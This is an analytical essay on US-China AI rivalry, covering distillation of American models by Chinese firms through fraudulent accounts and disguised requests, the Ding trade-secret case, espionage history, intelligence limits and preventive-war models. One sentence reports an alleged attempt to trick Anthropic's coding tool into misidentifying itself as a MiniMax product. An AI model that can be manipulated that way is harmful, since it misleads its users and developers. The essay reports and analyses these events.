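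The National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made the broadest accusation on 8 September. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), they accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) of extracting billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, since at least late 2024. The agencies said the companies did this "likely with Chinese government awareness". They also accused MiniMax of trying to trick Anthropic's coding tool into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

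Some details in the agencies' lists are puzzling. They include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but both came out in the second half of 2025, months after the original R1. The agencies may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models, but they say that campaign ended in mid-2025, before Sonnet 4.5 came out. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models. These problems don't undermine the main accusation, which agrees with what the companies had found, but they suggest that the agencies compiled the lists carelessly.

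### China's reply

China's embassy in Washington called the April accusations "pure slander" (PC Gamer, *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*). After the September advisory, China's foreign ministry attributed the country's progress to its own efforts and called for more cooperation with the United States (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, Associated Press).

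In July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, China's commerce ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models but argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. In September it called the technique neutral and accused Washington of a double standard. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the ministry also threatened to retaliate if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies.

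The ministry is right that distillation is common. Helen Toner, who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, told a Senate committee in April that AI companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones and that academics often distil companies' models for research (*Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, 2026). The American companies object because the Chinese ones broke their terms of use by using the outputs to build competing products. That is a breach of contract, but whether it is also theft of trade secrets is unsettled. How common distillation is also does not explain the fraudulent accounts and disguised requests.

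### How much capability did the copying transfer?

Nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how much distillation has helped them. Toner thought it clearly helped but was unlikely to be the main reason they keep up, since they also have inventive researchers and other sources of American know-how. The NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which are evidence of how much the companies wanted the model outputs, but not of how much they gained from them. The agencies may have secret evidence that Toner lacked, but they did not publish a measurement of the gain.

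Toner says developers train leading models on trillions of words of text, so even ten billion tokens of outputs would be around a thousandth of the total. Outputs are more useful in the later stages of training, which use much smaller sets of chosen examples. DeepSeek reported using about 800,000 examples to pass some of R1's abilities on to smaller models. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges are more than 16 times that number, while DeepSeek's known exchanges with Claude are less than a fifth of it. MiniMax therefore collected enough to make a real difference, but DeepSeek would have needed other sources. The comparison is rough because some exchanges were for grading answers.

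Measuring the gain properly would require comparing two versions of a model, one trained with the American outputs and one without. Only the Chinese companies could do this, and they have no reason to publish the result. Just Security notes that the gain probably varies with the ability being copied and with how well the developer can use the data.

Kratsios suggested in April that companies relying on distillation were building on "fragile foundations", because better defences could cut off their supply. Later releases don't yet support that. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in November, two months after the advisory, and trailed the best public models by less than any earlier flagship on Raschka's list. Either the defences weren't working yet or Moonshot depended on distillation less than the agencies thought.

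### Insiders, hackers and competitors

The best-known insider theft was by Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer who joined Google in 2019. From spring 2022 to spring 2023, he copied text from internal documents into the notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* puts the total at 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages. They covered the chips and software in the data centres where Google trains large models. By then a young Chinese technology company was trying to recruit Ding, and he later founded his own, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology.

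In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires intending the theft to benefit a foreign government or knowing that it would. Toner calls this the first conviction on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts but let the others stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Chhabria found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China had government ties or that Ding meant to give the secrets to officials. He wrote that by late 2023 Ding intended "to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

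Prosecutors had some evidence of a link to the state. Ding had applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai, promising to help China match international levels of computing power. According to the NE Herald, prosecutors also said he hoped to work with two state-controlled bodies. The problem for Chhabria was that this evidence dated from months after the uploads.

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is appealing against the dismissal of the espionage counts. On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on a start-up programme that had invested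 in it, and on three entities linked to that programme.

Hackers have stolen from AI companies too. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details of how the company developed its technology. The New York Times later reported that OpenAI's executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American laboratories. Toner thinks developers could use much of the data to train advanced models.

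American AI companies also accuse one another of theft. In September 2025 Elon Musk's xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that it had hired away xAI employees to obtain trade secrets. OpenAI denied this. The same month Scale AI sued Mercor, another supplier of training data, over documents that a departing employee had allegedly taken. These lawsuits do not prove theft, but they show that AI companies suspect it even where no foreign government is involved.

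### Has a state stolen a leading model?

No company or government has publicly confirmed that a state has stolen the weights of a leading AI model. Toner's list of known thefts includes algorithmic insights, chip designs and training data, but not weights. Weights have leaked in other ways, though. In 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers.

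The lack of public reports is weak evidence that no state has stolen model weights. British and American codebreakers identified Fuchs in 1949, years after he had passed on the bomb design. They also identified Hall, but the US government did not prosecute him because a trial would have revealed that it could read Soviet cables. His spying became public in 1995, half a century after the theft. A laboratory or government that discovered a theft of weights today might have equally good reasons to keep quiet.

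### Ordinary competition or a hunt for AGI?

An ordinary advantage would be reason enough for China to steal, so theft alone does not show that it sees AGI as a decisive prize. But thieves seeking such a prize would probably act differently from thieves seeking a commercial advantage.

| | Commercial catch-up | Hunt for a decisive prize |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Abilities that customers pay for, in models already on sale | Weights, unreleased models and methods, especially those that speed up AI research |
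| Direction | Companies and individuals seeking profit | Intelligence services choosing targets and running agents |
| Spending | As little as possible | Whatever the operation needs |
| Use of the results | Sale, or free release to win users | Secrecy, with the state deciding who may use them |

Most of the known targets are commercial. The NSA, CISA and FBI list customer-service dialogue and image creation among Alibaba's aims, and legal work and professional writing among DeepSeek's. Inoffensive answers about dissidents help a company satisfy Chinese censors but do not help it build AGI. Coding agents, the main target of the largest known campaign, are more ambiguous because they are among the most profitable AI products, but a laboratory would also want them to speed up its own research.

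Evidence of state direction is weak. Knowing about a campaign is much less than ordering it, and American intelligence agencies normally use "likely" to mean a probability of 55% to 80%. Fuchs and Hall, by contrast, reported to Soviet intelligence through couriers. But a government can encourage theft without ordering it. If Shanghai rewards people who bring valuable expertise and does not ask where they got it, someone like Ding can profit from stealing, and the state gets the technology without choosing a target.

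The spending also looks commercial. The agencies found Chinese companies buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers to save money. According to Just Security, the companies expect large benefits from distillation and almost no penalty. A business would have reason to distill models under those conditions even if it didn't believe in AGI.

Open release is the strongest evidence that alleged thefts are not attempts to gain a decisive advantage. Moonshot gave away the weights of Kimi K3, the model it had allegedly trained on Claude's outputs. Just Security points out that releasing such models for free harms American companies, which need revenue to fund their research. A government might welcome that harm as a way to slow the leader down, but it would give up any chance of keeping the models' abilities to itself.

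China's armed forces use DeepSeek's models. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research group that Just Security cites, has documented dozens of military contracts for systems built on them. But armies buy all kinds of useful software, so the contracts show that the models have military value, not that DeepSeek copied American models for military reasons.

The known thefts fit commercial catch-up much better than a hunt for AGI, and most of them would probably have happened even if nobody expected AGI. But they are weak evidence about whether a secret hunt is also under way. Suppose Chinese companies were 95% likely to distil American models for profit alone, and 99% likely to do so if their government was also hunting for AGI. Observing distillation would then raise the odds of such a hunt by only about 4%. The thefts that become public are also more likely to be commercial, because distillation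 leaves records on the owner's servers, while a skilled intelligence service would try to leave none.

The Soviet case is another reason not to infer a state's beliefs from what it steals. By Gordin's account, Stalin did not think nuclear weapons were very important strategically, but he understood how important the Americans thought they were. A state can run even a large theft because it takes a rival's beliefs seriously, without sharing them.

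The American government's response fits the idea of a strategic prize better than the thefts themselves do. Prosecutors charged Ding with espionage as well as theft, and the NSA helped write a warning about what are mostly breaches of contract. Just Security recommends going further, first with export restrictions on DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax and then, if they don't stop, with sanctions that would block their property and dealings with Americans. China has threatened countermeasures, which Just Security says might include restricting exports of critical minerals. In an earlier case of distrust over spying, the discovery in 1946 that the British physicist Alan Nunn May had spied for the Soviet Union may have made the great powers less likely to agree to put nuclear weapons under international control.

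## How well states can see a rival's progress

Governments spy on AI projects both to steal a rival's work and to learn how close the rival is to a breakthrough. Stolen work can be useful even if it is incomplete, but a government deciding whether to race harder or attack needs an accurate estimate of its rival's progress, and a wrong estimate could be worse than none. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) also depends on states noticing a bid for dominance in time to sabotage it.

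The same spy in a rival's laboratory can both track its progress and steal its technology. In December 2026 the Washington Post reported that the CIA was sharing some top-secret intelligence on China's AI work with leading American AI companies to help them keep their lead. Political Wire's *CIA Sharing Secret Intelligence with Top AI Companies* (2026) quotes the Post as saying that this appears to break with a long-standing policy against giving American companies foreign trade secrets. If Beijing concludes that whatever American spies see will reach American companies, it has more reason to hide even the facts that would reassure Washington.

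### How the United States found the Soviet bomb

On 3 September 1949 an American weather plane reached Alaska from Japan carrying filter papers to catch radioactive dust. One filter, exposed for three hours at 18,000 feet, gave 85 counts a minute on a radiation counter. According to Northrup and Rock, who later described the episode in the CIA's classified journal, 50 counts were enough to raise an alert. Under the threshold of 100 used until 1 August, this filter would not have raised one, but a second filter from the same flight, which gave 153, would have.

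The alert that led the United States to discover a Soviet atomic test in 1949 was the detection system's 112th. Natural events such as earthquakes had caused the other 111, according to Burr (2009), an analyst at the National Security Archive. The Air Force could tolerate so many false alarms because it responded to an alert only by sending up more planes. By 16 September, crews had collected more than 500 radioactive samples. A contractor and the Los Alamos laboratory analysed the fallout separately, British planes took their own samples, and the US Navy tested rainwater. The combined evidence established that the Soviet Union had exploded a plutonium bomb. Even then, some senior officials refused to believe it until they saw more evidence, according to the Modern War Institute.

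American analysts were much worse at predicting the test. Three days before President Truman announced it, a CIA paper repeated that the first Soviet bomb would most probably come in mid-1953. Yet the agency's director had already told Truman on 9 September that an atomic explosion was the leading explanation for the fallout, as History News Network's *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test* (2019) reports. CIA officers in Germany had also obtained details of Soviet production of a form of calcium used to make uranium metal, but the analysts had not considered them.

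In 1949, the United States detected the first Soviet nuclear test by collecting fallout on aircraft filters. This method could show that the Soviet Union had a bomb, but not that it was about to get one. A government that expects AGI to be decisive wants to know that a rival is close before the rival succeeds.

The 1949 case also offers some hope that the present difficulties in watching AI will not last. In December 1947, a panel chaired by Robert Oppenheimer expressed "grave doubts" about techniques for detecting distant nuclear explosions, according to Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb*. Those techniques worked less than two years later.

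### What outsiders can see of an AI project

Large data centres are easy to find because of their cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The chips at Google's site in Omaha use 237 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) estimates from satellite images, regulatory filings and chip data that the site has as much computing power as 199,000 H100s, but it labels its identification of Google DeepMind as the user "speculative". A data centre also looks much the same from above whether its chips are serving customers or doing AI research.

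Many chips are also unaccounted for. Of about 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but the large sites it has catalogued hold only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Epoch AI works from public sources, so intelligence agencies can presumably account for more of the chips.

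New methods are much harder to see. About half of the innovations behind two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing power to develop than eight H100s provide, according to research cited in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026). Scher considers computers that small effectively undetectable. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a developer eventually needs a big computer to test them. A rival could see the big computer but still not know what the developer was testing.

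Released models are also an imperfect guide, because they lag behind a laboratory's private models and their abilities may be partly copied. A joint report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) finds that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If so, an American analyst who judged China's own research by its released models would overestimate it.

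An analyst also needs to know what to look for. A nuclear explosion is a definite event, but AI may go from helping with research to running it without a clear moment of change. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* calls the proposed red lines "unclear and unmonitorable". Even when METR studied Anthropic with the company's cooperation, reasonable analyses gave quite different estimates of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up. A foreign spy would usually have less access and no one to explain the data.

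### Missed breakthroughs and false alarms

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that these limits could lead to two kinds of disaster. In a false negative, American spies miss a powerful new design and China gains dominance before the United States responds. In a false positive, they see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. The United States then sabotages a harmless project, and China may retaliate.

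Arnold agrees that states should watch chips and data centres closely, but warns against relying too heavily on this, because new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from less data could matter just as much. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 because its developers had done so much with modest hardware. Progress could also be too fast for spies to report in time, and it may be spread across many sites. At least a dozen American laboratories are working on leading models. A state that fears sabotage also has reason to make its progress look slower than it is.

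Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that leading AI development requires billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. They add that security at most laboratories is lax enough for capable states to obtain their information. They also say that, in most projections, self-improving AI would take months or years to reach superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act.

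Staff are another source of information. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people are relevant to leading AI research, few enough for an intelligence agency to identify many of them. Some might talk if another country offered their families asylum.

A state can probably tell from a rival's buildings whether it has a huge AI project, but leaks are more useful for judging how close that project is to a breakthrough. The researchers who reached OpenAI's internal code stopped there, but a spy could have gone on to read about unreleased models. China probably has an easier task than the United States, since Arnold expects Chinese laboratories to be much harder to infiltrate than American ones. American analysts can at least examine the many models that Chinese companies give away.

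Leaks may also become rarer when they matter most. As AI takes over research, a project needs fewer people who might talk, and Scher notes that AI systems are considerably harder to detect than human researchers. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility could drive states to escalate early or by mistake, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM.

### What a warning is worth

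Suppose a government thinks there is a 5% chance that its rival is close to a dangerous threshold. It watches for a signal, such as leading researchers who suddenly stop publishing. The signal appears 80% of the time if the rival is close, and 20% of the time, for some innocent reason, if the rival is not.

In 1,000 hypothetical cases, a rival is close to artificial general intelligence in 50, and a warning signal appears in 40 of those. The signal also appears in 190 of the other 950. Only 40 of the 230 signals are correct, so a government that sees one should put the chance that the rival is close at about 17%. If no signal appears, the chance falls to about 1%.

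| Chance before any signal | Signal appears if rival is close | Signal appears if rival is not close | Chance after one signal | Chance after two independent signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 20% | 17% | 46% |
| 5% | 90% | 20% | 19% | 52% |
| 5% | 80% | 2% | 68% | 99% |
| 20% | 80% | 20% | 50% | 80% |

Detecting more real breakthroughs does little to make an alarm more reliable. Nuclear safeguards aim for about a 90% chance of detecting a significant diversion of material, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025). Detecting AI breakthroughs at that rate would raise the chance that an alarm is real only from 17% to 19%, while cutting false alarms to 2% would raise it to 68%. A second signal also helps if it is independent, but two reports that rely on the same informant are worth little more than one. After the first Soviet atomic test in 1949,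 several laboratories could test fallout from different samples, whereas a suspicious silence among researchers provides no samples to test.

A leader told that the signal is "80% reliable" might take this to mean that the rival is 80% likely to be close to artificial general intelligence, when the chance in this example is 17%. A 17% chance easily justifies more spying, better security at home or a call to the rival's leader. Sabotage is much harder to justify, because 190 times out of 230 it would hit a rival that was not close. Participants in RAND's exercises wanted the government to be able to quickly assess claims about a rival's progress.

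Some leaders would find even 17% intolerable, especially if they thought losing the race would permanently end their country's independence. If they also thought the rival could go from the threshold to dominance in weeks, they might feel they could not wait for a second signal. Their starting estimate also matters a great deal. Someone who began at 20% would reach 50% on the same evidence, so two advisers could read the same report and honestly disagree about whether the country was in danger.

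False alarms also accumulate. If a government checked for this signal every quarter and its rival was never close, it would have a 59% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, assuming the checks were independent. If two rivals watched each other this way, the chance of at least one false alarm between them would be 83%.

### Would better intelligence calm the race?

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that uncertainty about a rival's capabilities and intentions causes more miscalculation than the capabilities themselves. She cites the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other and had repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She would like governments to be able to follow one another's progress through published test results and the size of computing projects. In the same collection, Jane Vaynman and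 Tristan Volpe warn that inspections intrusive enough to verify limits on AI could expose industrial secrets and military weaknesses.

The discovery of the Soviet bomb counts against Kreps's view. It made the United States less uncertain, but it also helped prompt NSC 68, a 1950 government report that called for massive military spending. Burr writes that the Soviet Union had kept its test secret to avoid provoking such a response.

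Emery-Xu and colleagues found that a race is safer when states know each other's capabilities, unless small leads are very likely to decide it. In one of their examples, the result reverses when a state that is ahead by a tenth of what it could gain by abandoning safety altogether has about a 65% chance of winning. If small leads matter more than that, states are safer when each knows only its own capability.

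Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the argument with four historical cases:

| | Rivals far apart | Rivals close together |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows only its own capability | Missile race of the 1950s: more risk | South Africa's secret nuclear programme: less risk |
| Both know both capabilities | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: less risk | Space race after Sputnik: more risk |

In the missile race, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States hurried to catch up. By 1961 the United States had learned that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. South Africa assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 without a public test, and no rival raced to match it. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, showed Americans that the Soviet space programme was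 ahead of theirs, and they put a satellite into orbit four months later.

These cases show that either effect can happen, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate the model, so the cases do not test it. The missile race also fits the model less well than the table suggests, because the United States kept building after learning it was far ahead and had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. A state that learns it is behind may not relax either. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports the opposite reaction in its title.

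The effect of good intelligence about a rival may also change during a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that small leads matter little while nobody knows how to build a technology, and matter more as the remaining steps become clear. American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission at the start of the Second World War, but the Americans began to hide theirs around 1940, when a bomb looked more achievable. If AGI follows the same course, knowing a rival's position could calm governments while AGI seems distant and alarm them once it seems close.

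In the model, a state that learns it is hopelessly behind can only slow down somewhat or keep racing. A real government could also use force, and it might choose its targets using the same intelligence that it used to conclude the race was lost.

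## When a state would attack to stop a rival

A government that thinks it is losing the race could use force or try to make a deal. War wastes so much that some deal should nearly always be better for both sides. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and the war would destroy 20. Each can expect 40 from fighting, so both would do better with an even split, which gives them 50 each.

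Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, found essentially two reasons why rational states fight even when such deals exist. States hide how strong or determined they are, so each may misjudge what the other will accept. They may also be unable to trust each other to keep a deal. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies both reasons to superintelligence. It argues that the lack of trust, in particular, creates a significant risk of war before any state builds it.

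### Why a promise may not be enough

Suppose the United States is about to build AGI and China could still stop it by force. Washington could promise to share the benefits and never to use AGI to coerce China. But once it had AGI, it would be strong enough to break the promise, and no court or police force could make it keep its word. Even if China believed the president was sincere, a successor could break the promise. If China expects the promise to be broken, it may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

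*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows that a rival's growth leads to war only when the shift in power is both large and fast. A state that gains strength slowly can keep the peace by making concessions each year, because the declining state will still get nearly as much next year as it could win by fighting now. A state that gains strength all at once would have to make all its concessions in advance, and it may not have enough to give.

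### A worked example

A simplified version of Powell's model shows how large the shift has to be. Two states divide a prize that yields 1 each year. Each year of waiting multiplies the value of a benefit by δ. If δ is 0.9, next year's prize is worth 0.9 today and the whole stream is worth 10. A war settles the dispute permanently. The winner takes everything, but the fighting destroys a share *d* of the prize in every year. The declining state wins with probability *q* if it fights now and *q*′ if it fights after its rival has become stronger. Its choices are worth:

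- Attack now: *q*(1 − *d*)/(1 − δ)
- Wait: at most 1 + δ*q*′(1 − *d*)/(1 − δ)

The 1 in the second line stands for the entire prize, which is the most the rising state can offer this year. From next year, it has to offer only as much as the declining state could win by fighting then.

Suppose δ is 0.9, *d* is 0.2, *q* is 0.5 and *q*′ is 0.05. For the declining state, attacking is worth 4 and waiting is worth at most 1.36, so it attacks even if its rival offers it everything for a year.

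The state may not be sure that the shift will happen. If *q* stays at 0.5 unless the shift happens, waiting is worth 4.6 without the shift and 1.36 with it. The state then attacks if it thinks the chance of the shift is above about 19%. In the earlier example of warning signals, a government that had these payoffs and expected a close rival to succeed would hold back after one signal, when the chance is 17%, and attack after a second, when it is 46%.

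Nuclear war would destroy much more. If *d* is 0.9, attacking is worth 0.5 and waiting is worth at least 1. Even certain victory would be worth only 1, so with these numbers the state never attacks.

The outcome depends heavily on who sets the terms after the shift. In the simplified version, the stronger state sets them and keeps everything the two sides save by not fighting. In Powell's own model of preventive war, the declining state makes the later offers and so keeps the savings. The table gives both versions, with δ at 0.9 and *q* at 0.5. The values of waiting assume that the shift is certain.

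| Share destroyed (*d*) | Later chance of winning (*q*′) | Value of attacking | Value of waiting if the stronger state sets later terms | Attacks if the chance of a shift exceeds | Value of waiting if the declining state sets later terms | Attacks if the chance of a shift exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 4 | 1.36 | 19% | 3.16 | 74% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 4 | 3.88 | 83% | 5.68 | Never |
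| 0.5 | 0.05 | 2.5 | 1.23 | 37% | 5.73 | Never |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1.05 | Never | 9.15 | Never |

For the same two states and the same war, the threshold can therefore range from 19% to 74%, depending on how they would share the benefits of peace. No government can observe that in advance, so it has to guess how a rival with AGI would treat it.

Whether the prospect of nuclear war restrains a state also depends on how much the state expects to keep once a rival has AGI. In Powell's version, a state never attacks if war would destroy half the prize or more, however much it cares about the future. In the simplified version, a state that cares enough about the future (δ above about 0.955) attacks even when war would destroy 90% of the prize (*d* = 0.9), because it expects almost nothing from peace. So a government that is certain a rival with AGI would take everything is much harder to deter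 than one that expects to keep something.

The model assumes there are only two states, each of which acts as a single person would and knows all the numbers. It also assumes the shift happens once, without anyone choosing it, whereas a real government could slow its own AI project to calm a rival. War in the model is all or nothing, but most of the attacks people discuss in connection with AI are limited strikes that might fail or merely delay the rival.

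### Chips and first strikes

Powell finds the same problem in bargaining over things that are themselves sources of power, such as a mountain pass that would help whoever held it in the next war. Chips could play a similar role in AI. If the United States offered China more chips in return for restraint, China would be stronger in the next negotiation and could ask for more. In Powell's model, such a concession leads to war only if it raises the other side's chance of winning by at least *d*/(1 − *d*). When *d* is 0.2, that is 25 percentage points, more than most single shipments could plausibly add.

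In the pre-emptive case, a large advantage from striking first can have the same effect even if neither side is growing. If attacking instead of being attacked raises a state's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points, again with *d* at 0.2, then under any division of the prize at least one side would do better by launching a surprise attack. AI could create such an advantage by making cyberattacks on command systems effective enough to cripple whichever side was hit first.

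Powell also describes a slower route to war, in which a state may prefer to fight if maintaining deterrence indefinitely would cost more than trying to remove the threat. A government that expected to spend decades hiding its missiles and guarding its laboratories from a rival's AI might make that comparison.

### RAND's study of preventive attack

The worked example takes for granted that the stronger state will exploit its position. Researchers at RAND treat this as one of the things a government has to judge. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper from May 2025, developed a framework for assessing when AGI might tempt states to go to war. RAND published a later version as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes its four main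 variables:

- the kind of shift in power that leaders expect
- how well the various forms of preventive action would work
- what they would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, either as a war or as excessive demands once the rival is stronger

The last variable explains why most shifts in power do not lead to war. For generations, Canada has bordered a far stronger country, the United States, without needing to attack it. China and the United States trust each other much less, so the same technical lead would be more dangerous between them.

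Burdette and Demelash analysed three scenarios in which pressure for preventive action could lead to war, and judged the probability of war low in absolute terms. They found an attack more likely when a state wants to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than when it wants to prevent a rival from gaining one. Most discussion of attacks on AI projects assumes the opposite, that the follower will attack the leader before it is too late.

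The worked example suggests one reason for their finding. Suppose a state with AGI has a 90% chance of winning a war now but would have only a 50% chance once its rival caught up. With *d* at 0.2 and the stronger state setting later terms, it attacks if it thinks its rival has more than about a 10% chance of catching up. The follower's threshold in the earlier case was 19%. A state that would probably win a war has less to gain from another year of peace. The state with AGI would also know that AGI worked, whereas a follower trying to prevent a monopoly would have to attack before anyone had seen what AGI could do.

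The leader would have little time to decide whether to attack. If its rival trailed by seven months, as Chinese models have on average, the monopoly might last no longer than that. If the rival had nuclear weapons, *d* would be close to 0.9, and the leader in this example would not attack unless AGI had already given it a way to limit retaliation.

The RAND finding is a judgement based on scenarios, since no state has had AGI, and it applies only to war. A government that would never start a war might still send a virus into a rival's data centre and hope that nobody could prove where it came from.

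### What leaders believe

According to the RAND report Clark quotes, attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. The danger is greater if they also expect the change to be fast and the first state's advantage to last. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, as Ding expects, a state that is behind can hope to catch up and has less reason to fight.

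Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks people who advise governments are in a difficult position, because leaders who understand how powerful AI might become could prepare for it better but might also be more willing to attack. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, advises a country that is ahead not to oversell AGI's military potential if its rival feels insecure. He admits that the American government has little control over such claims, because AI companies exaggerate to attract investors and get more attention than the government does.

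RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* suggests that uncertainty about AGI might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks when they cannot tell how large or how near the danger is. In the worked example, a state that would otherwise be sure of the shift becomes more cautious because of uncertainty, while one that would otherwise have ignored the shift becomes alarmed.

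Fearon, who wrote the 1995 article on why states fight, argued three decades later in Kreps and colleagues' collection that AGI gives states no good reason to attack pre-emptively. He expects that AGI won't shift power enough to justify an attack, because a country that has fallen behind in AI can still threaten nuclear war when its survival is at stake. In terms of the worked example, nuclear weapons raise *d* and keep *q*′ from falling very far.

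Fearon also objects to arguments that assume AGI could do anything the laws of physics allow. If that assumption were sensible, he says, the only rational policy would be to destroy all work on AGI everywhere at once. Racing to build it first would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with such power. The belief that AGI will be all-powerful is therefore a better argument for stopping every project than for bombing only a rival's.

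Fearon's argument is weaker for disputes where neither side's survival is at stake. He accepts that AGI could help a state seize or defend marginal territory, and that better targeting could help China in the opening stages of an attack on Taiwan. A government might fear losing such a contest, but it would also have less reason to risk a nuclear war over it.

### Attacks short of war

Mueller expects most great-power wars to remain easy to deter because the losses they would bring are obvious. He worries more about small attacks. An attacker could use missiles, computer viruses or saboteurs against chip factories, power lines or the models themselves, or could bribe, threaten or kill researchers and investors. The United States would know who had launched air strikes on its data centres, because few countries could carry them out and American sensors would detect them, but it might never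 learn who was behind a cyberattack or an unexplained fire.

Nuclear threats do little to deter attacks of this kind. Nobody would believe that the United States would start a nuclear war over a damaged transformer, and a state that expects to stay hidden may not fear any punishment. Making the attack harder is not enough either if a state loses almost nothing by trying. Mueller points out that it then has little reason not to try, even if the chance of success is tiny.

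A state that is losing the race might not mind retaliation in kind, because if each side destroyed the other's largest data centre, the side with the better project would lose more. Mueller compares this to a chess player who gives up a rook for the opponent's queen.

Small attacks also achieve less, because the American AI industry has many companies and sites. Mueller thinks that crippling it by physical force would take more than a few small strikes. The RAND report recommends spreading AGI development over several hardened data centres so that no single one is essential. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) sets out a strategy of making the industry resilient enough that attacking it would not be worthwhile.

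In September 2026 Jacob Stokes, who wrote the CNAS report on the competition between the US and China, said American agencies should start working out what intelligence would justify extreme measures to stop China from getting AGI first. These could include strikes on Chinese data centres. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called it "the height of recklessness" to bomb data centres over what they might do in future.

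Data centres are already targets in ordinary wars. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. Iran was not trying to stop anyone from building AGI, but its strikes make the idea of attacking data centres somewhat less novel.

### The Soviet bomb, 1945–1950

The United States knew after 1945 that its nuclear monopoly would end, and some Americans wanted to attack before it did. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in 1946 that a realistic country would destroy any other power's ability to make atomic weapons unless that power was a firm ally. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly called for a war to compel co-operation for peace. The government disowned the speech. Days later the Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, who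 had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet Union's bomb sites in a week.

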